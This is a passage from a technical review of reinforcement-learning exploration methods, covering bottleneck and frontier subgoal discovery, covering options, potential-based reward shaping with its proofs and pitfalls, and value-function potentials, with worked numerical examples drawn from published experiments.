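(moves from A to B)/(all moves from A) + (moves from B to A)/(all moves from B)

Suppose the agent makes 300 moves from squares in the left room, and two of them take it into the right room. It makes 200 moves from squares in the right room, and one takes it back. The sum is 2/300 + 1/200, or about 0.012. If the dividing line ran across the middle of an open room, the agent might cross it on one move in ten in each direction, and the sum would be 0.2. Şimşek and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, after a small correction for limited data.

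If an agent happens to spend time in one half of an empty room and then in the other, the room can seem to have a doorway in the middle. To avoid such false subgoals, L-Cut accepts a state as a subgoal only if it lies on the boundary in a large enough share of many separate maps. In the taxi task, 64 per cent of its subgoals were true bottlenecks, and nearly all the rest were within two steps of one. Agents using L-Cut improved earlier than agents using relative novelty.

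Betweenness measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states:

b(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v)/σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σₛₜ(v) is the number that pass through v, and the sum covers all pairs of other states. If each room has 100 squares, there are 20,000 ordered pairs with one square in each room, and every path between them uses the doorway, so its betweenness is 20,000. With two equally good doors, each would get about 10,000, so both would still stand out. This is a clear advantage over diverse density, which multiplies its evidence together, so every success that went another way lowers a door's score.

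The disadvantage of betweenness is that computing it requires the whole map. Klissarov and colleagues see this as the main obstacle for bottleneck methods, since most work on explicit maps of separate states and struggle with large or continuous environments. They also note that, with a few exceptions, researchers don't understand well how aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward.

### Covering options

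Covering options start from a more direct question, which is how long a random agent takes to visit every state. This is the cover time. An agent that has visited every state must have found the reward, wherever it is, so a shorter expected cover time puts a tighter limit on the expected search. Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, use a known bound for a map of n states. When n is large, the expected cover time is at most about

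n² ln n / λ₂

where λ₂, the algebraic connectivity, measures how well connected the map is. Their program raises λ₂ by adding links. It gives each state a number, chosen so that neighbouring states have similar numbers, and picks the states with the highest and lowest. It then creates one option that leads from the first to the second and another that leads back, adds the link to the map, and repeats the process. None of this uses the task reward.

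In the two-room grid, the chosen states would be on opposite sides of the doorway and far from it. The options would carry the agent through the doorway without stopping there.

In a four-room grid, eight of these options cut the expected cover time by 39 per cent, from 1,094.8 steps to 672.0. Eigenoptions, a related method, cut it to 695.9. The bound on cover time fell by about 65 per cent, much more than the cover time itself. Jinnai and colleagues prove only that the bound improves, and adding a link can lengthen the actual cover time in some maps.

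In most of the researchers' tests, the program had a complete map or one built from earlier random walks. In a harder test, it created options while the agent was learning. In a large maze, agents with these options reliably found the goal, while an agent with only single moves never did. The researchers also tried to compute betweenness for the same maze, but stopped after more than 20 minutes without a result.

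A shorter cover time does not guarantee faster learning. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares similar options across several tasks and reports large gains from covering options and betweenness in a car-racing task, but no real difference in the four-room grid. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, covering options and eigenoptions made learning worse.

### Subgoals that slow learning

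An option changes where a random agent spends its time. If the agent picks equally among four moves and an option that leads to the doorway from anywhere, it makes an average of four moves between trips to the doorway. If the goal is twelve moves from the doorway, only 7 per cent of its excursions last long enough to reach it (0.8¹²), even if every move is in the right direction. McGovern and Barto's option is less likely to pull the agent back too often, because the agent can start it only from states that came shortly before the doorway on a saved path.

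*Successor Options* (2019) reports the same effect in practice, with agents spending most of their time near their subgoals. To counter this, it makes agents choose options less often than single moves. An option can also run for too long. *Exploration–Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) tested options that repeat a move in one direction and found that shorter runs can help, but agents whose options ran for too long learned more slowly than agents with no options.

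Other experiments varied the choice of subgoal. *Option Discovery in the Absence of Rewards with Manifold Analysis* (2020) compared 20 options leading to random states with 20 leading to states chosen from the structure of the map. The agent learned more slowly with the random options, and results still varied widely after 300 episodes, depending on which states were drawn. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) added two irrelevant options to an agent that already had two useful ones. This slowed learning in both of its dungeon-game tasks, although the agent eventually caught up. Adding duplicates of the useful options made no significant difference, so the slowdown came from the options' irrelevance rather than their number.

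A well-placed subgoal helps little if the agent can't reach it reliably. *S3* (2026) describes an agent with a manager that sets subgoals and a worker that pursues them. The manager gets an extra reward for setting subgoals with predictable outcomes. This reward helped most near bottlenecks and irreversible steps, where a small mistake can leave the agent unable to go back.

### Subgoals at the edge of the known

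Several recent methods look for the frontier, the edge of the region the agent knows, instead of a bottleneck. Search-Inspired Exploration (SIERL), the method Sotirchos and colleagues tested in narrow hallways, scores how well the agent knows the route to a state. It multiplies together a factor of N/(N + 1) for each state on the route, where N is the number of visits to that state. A route of ten states scores 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if each has 99 visits, but only 0.35 if each has nine. SIERL treats states that score above a set limit, between 0.7 and 0.95 depending on the task, as too familiar to serve as subgoals.

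From the remaining states, the program favours practised ones that are easy to reach from the start and from which the goal is easy to reach, using a learned value function to estimate both. The agent heads for the chosen subgoal and then for the main goal. The subgoals change where the agent goes but add nothing to its task reward.

Sotirchos and colleagues compared SIERL with four other agents. SIERL matched a count-based novelty bonus in the hallways but did worse in a four-room grid. It did better in a hallway where moves sometimes slipped sideways. Its clearest advantage was in the larger rooms, where it beat every other agent at reaching randomly chosen places. The novelty-bonus agent had mostly settled into the shortest path to the main goal. Choosing frontier subgoals at random made SIERL notably worse at reaching the main goal in the four-room grid, so not every frontier state is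 a good subgoal.

SIERL needs to count visits to separate states, but a robot moving through continuous space has no separate states to count. *Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) trains a network to place states close together if the agent can move between them quickly. The program divides this learned space into square cells and records the fewest steps the agent has taken between each pair of cells. It then finds the cell farthest from the start, plans the shortest route there, and gives the agent points along the route as subgoals. At the frontier, the agent heads for the cells it has visited least.

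They tested this on simulated robots, including a four-legged one in several mazes, with five training runs per task. In the two most complex mazes, their method clearly outperformed all four alternatives, one of which had no subgoals. In a four-room maze, a method given the robot's coordinates in advance learned slightly faster. Between 20 and 40 per cent of the four-legged robot's episodes were trips to the frontier. Raising this share too far slowed exploration because the robot got too little practice at reaching its subgoals. The planned routes can become invalid if objects in the environment move.

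With images, it is also hard to decide what counts as reaching a subgoal. If picking up a key is useful but the subgoal is to match one screen exactly, the agent must hold the key and stand in the same place as in that screen. With 100 possible positions, it might need 100 subgoals just for picking up the key. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, argue that such subgoals become so numerous that they overwhelm the agent and hinder its progress on the task.

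When novelty spikes, the program compares that screen with low-novelty screens from the same stretch of play to find which parts account for the spike. One way is to replace each part with its low-novelty counterpart and measure how far the novelty falls. The subgoal reward is 1 whenever those parts match the original screen, regardless of the rest. The agent keeps the skill it learns from this reward, so it can still return to the place after the novelty bonus has faded.

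Bagaria and colleagues tested the method on a grid with keys and locked doors, an image-based taxi task and Montezuma's Revenge. It outperformed agents without subgoals in all three. It also outperformed an agent that found subgoals the same way but had to match the whole image, which is good evidence that the narrower subgoals caused the gain.

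## When does an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Suppose a maze has a subgoal that pays 0.1 on every arrival, and the agent can step off it and back on, arriving every second step. At γ = 0.99, the return from doing this forever, counted from the first arrival, is

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

As in the chain of twenty steps, looping is the best policy for the combined reward, even if the goal is one step away, because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. To make the loop worth less than 1, the designer would have to cut the subgoal reward below 0.02, or below 0.002 at γ = 0.999.

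Something similar happened in an early experiment with a simulated bicycle. An agent can learn to balance from only a penalty for falling over, which took about 500 falls on average according to Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). Riding to a goal is harder, because the agent must also head for a distant place while balancing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to do both in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, as they explain in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned the bonus on the part of each circle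 where it approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

This problem still occurs. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) gave agents in small grid worlds a bonus for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares took six actions, including turns, and had a return of about 2.0, roughly what the agent could get by going to the goal. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

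Klassen illustrates the repair with a short row of positions leading to a goal. Each move earns −1, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move forward. A move forward and a move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so the agent can keep gaining reward by going back and forth. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

### Potential-based shaping

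Potential-based shaping turns this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. Each move from s to s′ then earns an added reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the designer assigns a number to each state, and the reward added at each step is the next state's number multiplied by the discount factor, minus the current state's number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that any policy that is optimal with this added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa, whatever numbers the designer chose.

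To see why, follow any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀).

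This total depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return with the bonus also falls 0.1 short without it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the result also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, because the terms cancel along every path.

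For the loop at the start of this section, let Φ be 1 at the subgoal and 0 everywhere else. Entering the subgoal now adds a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and leaving it adds 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1.

| Step | Move | Fixed reward | Discounted total | Potential-based reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Leave | 0 | 0.100 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Enter | 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
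| 4 | Leave | 0 | 0.198 | −1 | 0 |

The penalty for leaving the subgoal is slightly larger than the reward for entering it, but it comes a step later, and discounting makes the two equal. If the agent stays on the subgoal, it receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at each step, and over time these small losses cancel the 0.99 from arriving. But the agent still receives that 0.99 on arrival, so the bonus can draw it to the subgoal during learning.

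This potential has a practical drawback, which is that the agent loses 1 when it leaves the subgoal, even if it is heading for the goal. A potential that counts the subgoals already reached avoids this. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid where the agent must pick up four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The state includes the number of flags collected so far, n, and the potential is

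Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is the estimated number of steps straight to the goal. If t is 40, the first flag raises the potential from −36 to −28. The agent cannot put the flag back, so it can neither lose this gain nor earn it twice.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowledge of the environment, no other added reward that depends only on the transition is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) adapt the argument to a broader setting. Suppose a bonus exceeds the potential-based form by Δ on one transition. Then there is an environment in which the agent must choose between that transition and another whose task reward is Δ/2 higher. The agent should choose the second, but with the bonus, the first gives a total reward Δ/2 higher.

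By the converse, other bonuses can do harm in some environment, but they won't always. For example, a subgoal reward of 0.01 would make the opening loop worth 0.50, which is less than the return from a nearby goal but more than the 0.37 from a goal 100 steps away.

A bonus given only once per episode also doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such a bonus can't be collected repeatedly but can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose the goal is 10 steps away, and a 30-step detour passes a milestone that gives a reward of 0.3 on step 15. The direct route has a discounted return of 0.91. The detour has 0.75 from the goal and 0.26 from the milestone, a total of 1.01, so the agent takes the detour.

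### When the episode ends

The cancellation requires each potential to be subtracted on the next step, which can't happen if the episode ends first. In the loop, an agent that enters the subgoal on its tenth and last step collects 0.99 and never loses the 1 for leaving. Discounted to the start of the episode, that reward is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which could outweigh the task reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this as the reason for setting the potential of every terminal state to zero.

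When other potentials are negative, the rule that terminal states have potential 0 can give an agent an immediate bonus for dying. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a potential that rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, in a grid where stepping into lava ends the episode. The lava is a terminal state, so its potential must also be 0. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava gives a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over the whole episode, both endings bring the same total bonus, and only the goal brings the task reward, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has only begun to learn may respond to the immediate reward. With the straight-line potential, agents died in the lava more than twice as often early in training.

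A time limit raises a different issue, because the agent could have continued from the state where time ran out. If the designer leaves that state's potential unchanged, its discounted value remains in the total added reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99. Since 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04, the remainder was at most about 4 per cent of the largest potential. With a limit of ten steps, it could be about 90 per cent.

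### Why novelty bonuses fall outside the theorem

The theorem covers added rewards that depend only on the state the agent leaves, its action and the state it enters. A novelty bonus also depends on the past, because it shrinks as the agent revisits a state. Molinghen and Lenaerts note that exploration bonuses can therefore change the best policy, as a badly designed subgoal reward can.

The potential can also change over time, and the terms still cancel if the program subtracts the same number that it added one step earlier. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 proof of this by Devlin and Kudenko to keep improving its potential throughout training. However, Lidayan and colleagues note that the proof doesn't cover tasks divided into episodes. A later method restores the guarantee for these tasks by cancelling all of an episode's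 bonuses on its last step. Lidayan and colleagues consider this unsuitable for rewarding an agent for gaining information, because what it learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any added reward into a potential-based one, which other researchers showed in 2022 could change the best policy. The 2022 researchers instead proposed shrinking the added reward until it disappears by the end of training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews twelve families of changing rewards and finds that the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains is unresolved.

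### Learning as a decision about what to know

Lidayan and colleagues define a state as the agent's physical situation s together with its history h, which contains all its observations, actions and rewards since training began. The agent starts with probabilities for the different environments it might be in and updates them with each observation. This decision problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP. A learning algorithm is a policy for the BAMDP, because it uses the history to choose each action. The best algorithm earns the most task reward over the agent's whole lifetime, including the time spent learning.

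Their example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed yielding a reward of 21 per step. With probability 0.1, a nearby bush yields 150 on every step; otherwise it always yields nothing. Each trip between the plants gives a reward of −5. At γ = 0.95, staying on the weed has a return of 21/0.05 = 420, while moving to the bush permanently has an expected return of only 280. But checking the bush and going back if it is empty has an expected return of 600. Many common algorithms would never leave the weed, because they compare fixed policies under their current beliefs without accounting for what they might learn. A bonus for gathering information can correct this mistake.

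The framework splits the best achievable value of a state into two parts:

V\*(s, h) = [V\*(s, h) − V\*(s, h₀)] + V\*(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the history at the start. The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much better the agent can do from s because of what it has learned. The rest is the value of opportunity, which is what s would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing.

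On the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If the caterpillar knew that the bush was full, the value would be −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845, so this information is worth 2,245. If it knew that the bush was empty, the value would be 420, so this information is worth −180. Bad news counts as a loss under this definition because the 600 already includes the chance that the bush is full. On average, knowing about the bush in advance is worth 0.1 × 2,245 − 0.9 × 180 = 62.5.

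Most added rewards are rough measures of either the value of information, as with count bonuses and prediction errors, or the value of opportunity, as with rewards for getting close to a goal or reaching a subgoal. A bonus helps when it tracks the true value and misleads when it doesn't, as with prediction error on a randomly flickering display. A reward for completing a necessary subtask for the first time measures both values, since the agent has learned how to do the subtask and is closer to finishing.

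### Potentials over histories

Shaping works in the larger problem too. The potential φ is now a function of the history, and the added reward at step t is

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

For example, φ could be the number of different states the agent has visited since training began. If that number is 10 and γ = 0.99, entering a new state adds a reward of 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, while entering a familiar one adds 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.10. Both rewards fall as the number grows, but the reward for a new state is always 0.99 higher than for a familiar one.

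As before, the intermediate terms in the sum cancel, this time over all of training, leaving −φ(h₀). Lidayan and colleagues prove that the best learning algorithm with such a reward is also the best without it, and that only rewards of this form guarantee this in every case. The result applies directly to meta-learning, in which an outer program trains a learning algorithm on many tasks.

They tested it on a simple gambling problem. Each task had two levers, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, and the agent had ten pulls to find and use the better one. They measured regret, the expected payout lost by not always pulling the better lever. Choosing at random gives a regret of 4, and pulling only the worse lever gives 8. Without an added reward, the outer program at first produced agents that tried both levers too much, and it corrected this only gradually.

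The researchers therefore counted how often an agent pulled whichever lever had paid out first. Agents that used this count as the potential reached low regret sooner and still ended up with the best strategy. Agents that received the count itself as a reward never reached the best regret. The first lever to pay out is usually the better one, but if the very first pull pays out, there is a one in ten chance that it was the worse lever. Agents rewarded for the count kept pulling that lever whatever it paid afterwards.

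### Potentials that can only rise

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually evaluates a policy by its return in a single episode, so the bonuses do not fully cancel. Over an episode of N steps beginning at time t, they add up to γᴺφ(hₜ₊ₙ) − φ(hₜ). The agent cannot change the initial potential φ(hₜ), but it can raise the final potential by discovering something new. The best policy for that episode might therefore be to explore and ignore the goal.

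This conflict fades if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, because it must then level off. For any small ε, there is a time after which the potential will rise by less than ε in total. Lidayan and colleagues prove that from then on, a policy that maximises the combined return comes within ε of the best task return. In a finite environment, the number of different states visited meets both conditions, but the running total of a β/√N bonus has no upper limit. The theorem gives no bound on how long the levelling off will take. It also assumes episodes of equal length, so if an episode ends early, the agent must receive the remaining bonuses on its last step.

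A test with 100 levers shows the difference between a potential that levels off and a bonus that doesn't. One lever paid 10 and the others paid nothing, and the potential was the number of different levers tried. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has tried all 100 levers loses 10 on every pull, whichever lever it chooses, so the paying lever is still better by 10. In 32 runs, agents with this reward tried more levers on average than agents relying on ε-greedy exploration, and still settled on the paying lever. Other agents got a bonus for the variety of their last ten pulls. By the formula, ten different levers would earn about 23 per step, more than the 10 from the paying lever. These agents kept switching between the paying lever and others.

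Mountain Car is a harder test. A car sits in a valley and must reach a flag on one slope, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first climb the opposite slope to build momentum. Each step gives a reward of -1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three added rewards based on the car's displacement, its horizontal distance from the lowest point, with ten training runs for each.

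In the simplest version, the agent received a bonus of four times its displacement on every step. This helped it get further up the slopes early in training, but it later learned to avoid the flag. At any displacement above 0.25, the bonus exceeded the step penalty, so the agent gained reward on each step, and reaching the flag would have ended those gains. A smaller bonus might have been harmless, as the researchers note that the outcome depends on the bonus's scale.

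The researchers then used ten times the current displacement as an ordinary potential. This preserved the best policy but did not help the agent learn, probably because the car has to roll back to gain speed and loses reward whenever it does. Rolling from a displacement of 0.3 to 0.2 reduces the reward by 10 × (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2) = 1.02.

The version that worked used the greatest displacement the car had reached in training, smoothed so that one lucky swing did not use up the whole bonus. This value never falls, and the width of the valley limits it. When it is 0.3, the penalty for rolling back is only 10 × (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.03. Agents with this reward learned to reach the flag sooner than agents with no added reward, and they did not learn to avoid the flag. Both potentials had the guarantee, so it cannot explain why only one helped. Greatest displacement helped because it recorded what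 the agent had discovered, whereas using current displacement penalized the agent for rolling back, which it had to do to reach the flag.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these theorems are about how policies' returns compare. They don't cover whether an agent will find the best policy or how long it will take. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment.

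Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain why. Several standard algorithms store an estimated value for each action in each state. Giving such an algorithm a potential-based reward produces the same updates as leaving the reward unchanged and adding the potential to its initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good. In the chain of twenty steps, a potential that rises with each correct move would point the agent in the right direction from the beginning. A potential that is highest at the start of the chain would make wrong moves look attractive, and the agent would have to correct those estimates through experience.

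The timing of an added reward also affects learning. Molinghen and Lenaerts used a potential-based reward in their laser game, rewarding the team the first time each agent crossed each laser in an episode. The agents learned a good policy much faster than without it. The researchers then delayed the reward by one to four steps, which left the best policy and the number of rewards unchanged. Agents learned worse policies as the delay increased.

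Khabibullaev and Dandekar varied only the added reward. In the lava grid, which could be crossed only through a single gap, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with the task reward alone. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, made no detectable difference.

Even the better potential sometimes failed. In a grid with a wall instead of lava, some agents that could see only a five-by-five area got stuck in loops and never learned the task. A small reward for doing nothing may have been one cause. With a potential of −1 at the start, each step spent standing there earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Over 324 steps this adds up to 3.24, whereas the total bonus for a quick success is only a little above 1. With discounting, standing still earns less than reaching the goal, 0.96 compared with 1. But the algorithm learns from rescaled individual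 rewards and from estimates over shorter stretches, not directly from this discounted total. The researchers therefore raised the potential by a constant, which made the reward for standing still slightly negative. Some agents still got stuck, so the reward for doing nothing cannot be the whole explanation.

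## Can a learned value function say which steps count as progress?

If a potential works like a first guess at the value of each state, the ideal potential would be the right answer. This is V\*(s), the return from state s under the best policy. The agent's total reward for a step, made up of the task reward r and the added reward, is then

r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s)

V\*(s) equals the task reward for the best step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An optimal step therefore earns a total of 0, and any other step earns less. If outcomes are random, this holds on average.

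Suppose a corridor ends at a goal that gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. The last square before the goal has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. From a square with value V, a step towards the goal earns 0.9 × V/0.9 − V = 0. A step away earns 0.9 × 0.9V − V = −0.19V.

| Move | Reward in general | 5 steps from the goal (V = 0.656) | 20 steps from the goal (V = 0.135) |
|---|---|---|---|
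| Towards the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still | −0.10V | −0.066 | −0.014 |
| Away from the goal | −0.19V | −0.125 | −0.026 |

The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the immediate reward shows whether a step was a mistake. In the chain of twenty steps, every wrong move would bring an immediate penalty. An agent that never repeats a penalised move would make at most 20 wrong moves, so it would reach the end by its 21st attempt rather than after about a million.

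### Before the first reward

In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) credit Ng, Harada and Russell with the idea of using V\* as a potential. They point out that the idea is circular, because the agent would need the solution in order to find it.

In practice, the agent has only an estimate of V\*. If all its estimates start at 0 and it has not yet found any reward, the added reward is 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 for every move. If they all start at 0.5, the added reward is −0.05 for every move, which is no more helpful. A neural network's initial estimates vary between states, but only at random.

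After the first success in the chain, a one-step update raises the value of only the last state before the end. Entering that state now earns an added reward, but the agent must guess correctly 18 times to get next to it, which happens in about one of every 262,144 attempts. Replaying the successful attempt from memory would spread the value to earlier states much faster, but the agent would still need to succeed once by chance first.

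A value function can also learn from novelty bonuses, which the agent can receive before it reaches the task reward. But Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an action's estimated value then rises only after the agent has received a higher bonus from it. They propose using the errors of an ensemble instead.

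### The agent's own estimate as a potential

Once the agent has found some reward, the designer can turn its value estimates into an added reward. This should be based on the change in value, not the value itself. If the corridor gave the agent the value of its square on every step, waiting next to the goal would earn 1 per step, a return of 10, while reaching the goal would end the episode with a return of 1. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) warns that an agent that directly maximises an incorrect value function may get stuck in places that are only locally good, and suggests potential-based shaping as a weaker signal.

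Adamczyk and colleagues use the potential Φ(s) = ηV(s), where V(s) is the agent's current estimate and η sets the strength of the added reward. The potential changes as the agent learns. In the simplest form of value learning, with learning rate α, the change to V(s) after each step is

α[r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)] = α(1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The right-hand side is an ordinary update without shaping, but with a higher learning rate and a smaller task reward. With η = 1, the learning rate doubles and the reward halves. The added reward therefore changes how fast the agent learns from rewards it has already found, but gives it no new information about the task.

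Adamczyk and colleagues prove that learning converges and still ranks the actions in each state correctly if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is only about 0.005. They tested much larger values on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting, and η ≈ 2 worked best overall. The median score rose from about 45 to 60 per cent of human level. With the best setting for each game, scores rose by more than 10 per cent in 21 games and fell in six.

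Those counts probably overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers picked the best of six strengths for each game after seeing the results. The Atari agents also used a more complicated update, so the equivalence above is only approximate for them. The gains are consistent with faster learning from rewards the agent has already found, but they are not evidence that the method finds a first reward sooner.

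### Values learned from demonstrations

Demonstrations already contain routes to the goal, so a value function can be learned from them before the agent reaches the goal itself. In *Learning from Trajectories via Subgoal Discovery*, Paul, van Baar and Roy-Chowdhury (2019) used demonstrations to compare two potentials, a value function fitted to the demonstrations and the number of subgoals the agent had passed.

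To find the subgoals, their program works as follows:

1. It cuts each demonstration into the same number of equal parts and numbers them in order.
2. It trains a network to predict the part number from the state.
3. It corrects the predictions so that the numbers never fall along a demonstration.
4. It retrains the network on the corrected numbers and repeats the process until few of them change.

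The potential is the predicted part number. At γ = 0.99, moving from part 2 to part 3 earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97, while a step within part 2 earns −0.02. Both potentials use the same formula and leave the best policy unchanged.

The three tasks were tilting a board to roll a ball to the centre of a circular maze, walking a simulated four-legged robot to a target, and walking the same robot through a U-shaped maze. All agents first learned to imitate the demonstrations. In three runs per task, agents with the subgoal reward learned all three tasks. Agents with the value-based reward showed no sign of learning in either maze. On the open walk to the target, the value-based agents learned faster at first, but the subgoal agents later caught up.

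Paul and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the value function near the start. If one demonstration takes 200 steps and another takes 400, their discounted returns from the start are 0.134 and 0.018 at γ = 0.99. With few demonstrations, the average of such different returns is unreliable. Part numbers avoid this problem because both demonstrations begin in part 1 and end in the last part.

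In the corridor, a small error in the estimated values does more damage far from the goal than near it. The true values of the squares 19 and 20 steps away are 0.150 and 0.135, so an error of 0.02 in one estimate can reverse their order. The agent would then earn more for stepping back than for stepping forward. Next to the goal, neighbouring values differ by 0.1, so the same error would do no harm. An agent starts far from the goal and most needs guidance there, but that is also where small errors are most likely to mislead it.

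Reward size may also explain the results. The subgoal reward is close to 1 at every boundary, whereas value differences near the start of a long route are tiny even when they are correct. The experiment did not separate the effects of accuracy and size. The subgoal method also needs someone to choose the number of parts. In the U-shaped maze, agents learned much more slowly with five parts than with ten or more.

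Neither potential is reliable in states the demonstrations never visited, because the network still predicts a part number there, which may be far too high. Paul and colleagues therefore trained a second network to measure how much a state differs from those in the demonstrations, and set the potential to 0 wherever this measure exceeds a threshold. The correction mattered most in the ball maze when the demonstrations were close to optimal and so covered few states. Agents there got stuck in the outermost ring without the correction but solved the maze consistently with it.

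### Subgoals chosen by value

MASER and HAVEN, the two methods that failed in Molinghen and Lenaerts's laser game, both use value estimates to guide teams of agents. *MASER* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) picks each agent's subgoal from stored episodes. It scores each moment by an equal mix of the agent's own estimated value and the team's average, and the agent's observation at the highest-scoring moment becomes its subgoal. At every step, the agent then loses a small amount of reward in proportion to its distance from the subgoal. This penalty is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

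Jeon and colleagues tested MASER on four battles from the video game StarCraft II, with ten runs each. It clearly outperformed the other methods in the harder battles, and choosing subgoals at random worked less well. They call the reward sparse, but a team received 200 for a win and 10 for each enemy killed, and lost 5 for each ally killed. The value estimates could therefore identify promising situations long before the first win.

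HAVEN gives each agent a high-level policy that chooses a general course of action every k steps and a low-level policy that chooses the individual moves. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *HAVEN*, reward the low-level policy with

[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]/k

on each of the k steps, where R is the task reward collected over those steps, and s and s′ are the states before and after them. If k = 3, R = 0, γ = 0.95 and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.8, each step earns (0.76 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.09. A useful move and a wasted one in the same group earn the same added reward.

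Xu and colleagues first measured progress by comparing the estimated value of the chosen action with that of the best action. This did not work well, and they suspect the estimates were inaccurate for actions the agent rarely took. Their final method uses state values instead, which the agent can update whichever action it takes.

If every state has the same estimated value and there is no task reward, HAVEN's added reward is zero or the same everywhere, and MASER's choice of subgoal is arbitrary. The laser game is close to this situation.

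### Bottlenecks without rewards

Molinghen and Lenaerts define a bottleneck more strictly, as a smallest set of transitions whose removal would cut off every route from the start to the goal. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its transitions gives more than the base reward. In the twenty-step chain, each correct move is a bottleneck by itself, and only the last is rewarded.

In the laser game, each agent can block lasers of its own colour but dies if it walks into a beam of a different colour. The reward is 1 for reaching an exit or collecting a gem, −1 for a death, which also ends the episode, and 0 for crossing a laser.

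The main map had four agents and three lasers. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained MASER, HAVEN and three standard methods for teams (VDN, QMIX and QPLEX) for 4 million steps, with 16 runs of each. They measured the exit rate, the share of agents that reached an exit. Neither MASER nor HAVEN beat VDN, which adds up the agents' individual values.

The researchers then added their potential-based reward for first crossings. The potential was minus the number of first crossings remaining, counting each agent and laser separately, so it started at −12. At γ = 0.95, the first crossing earned 0.95 × (−11) + 12 = 1.55, compared with 0.6 for a step without a crossing. All five methods now reached an exit rate of 1.

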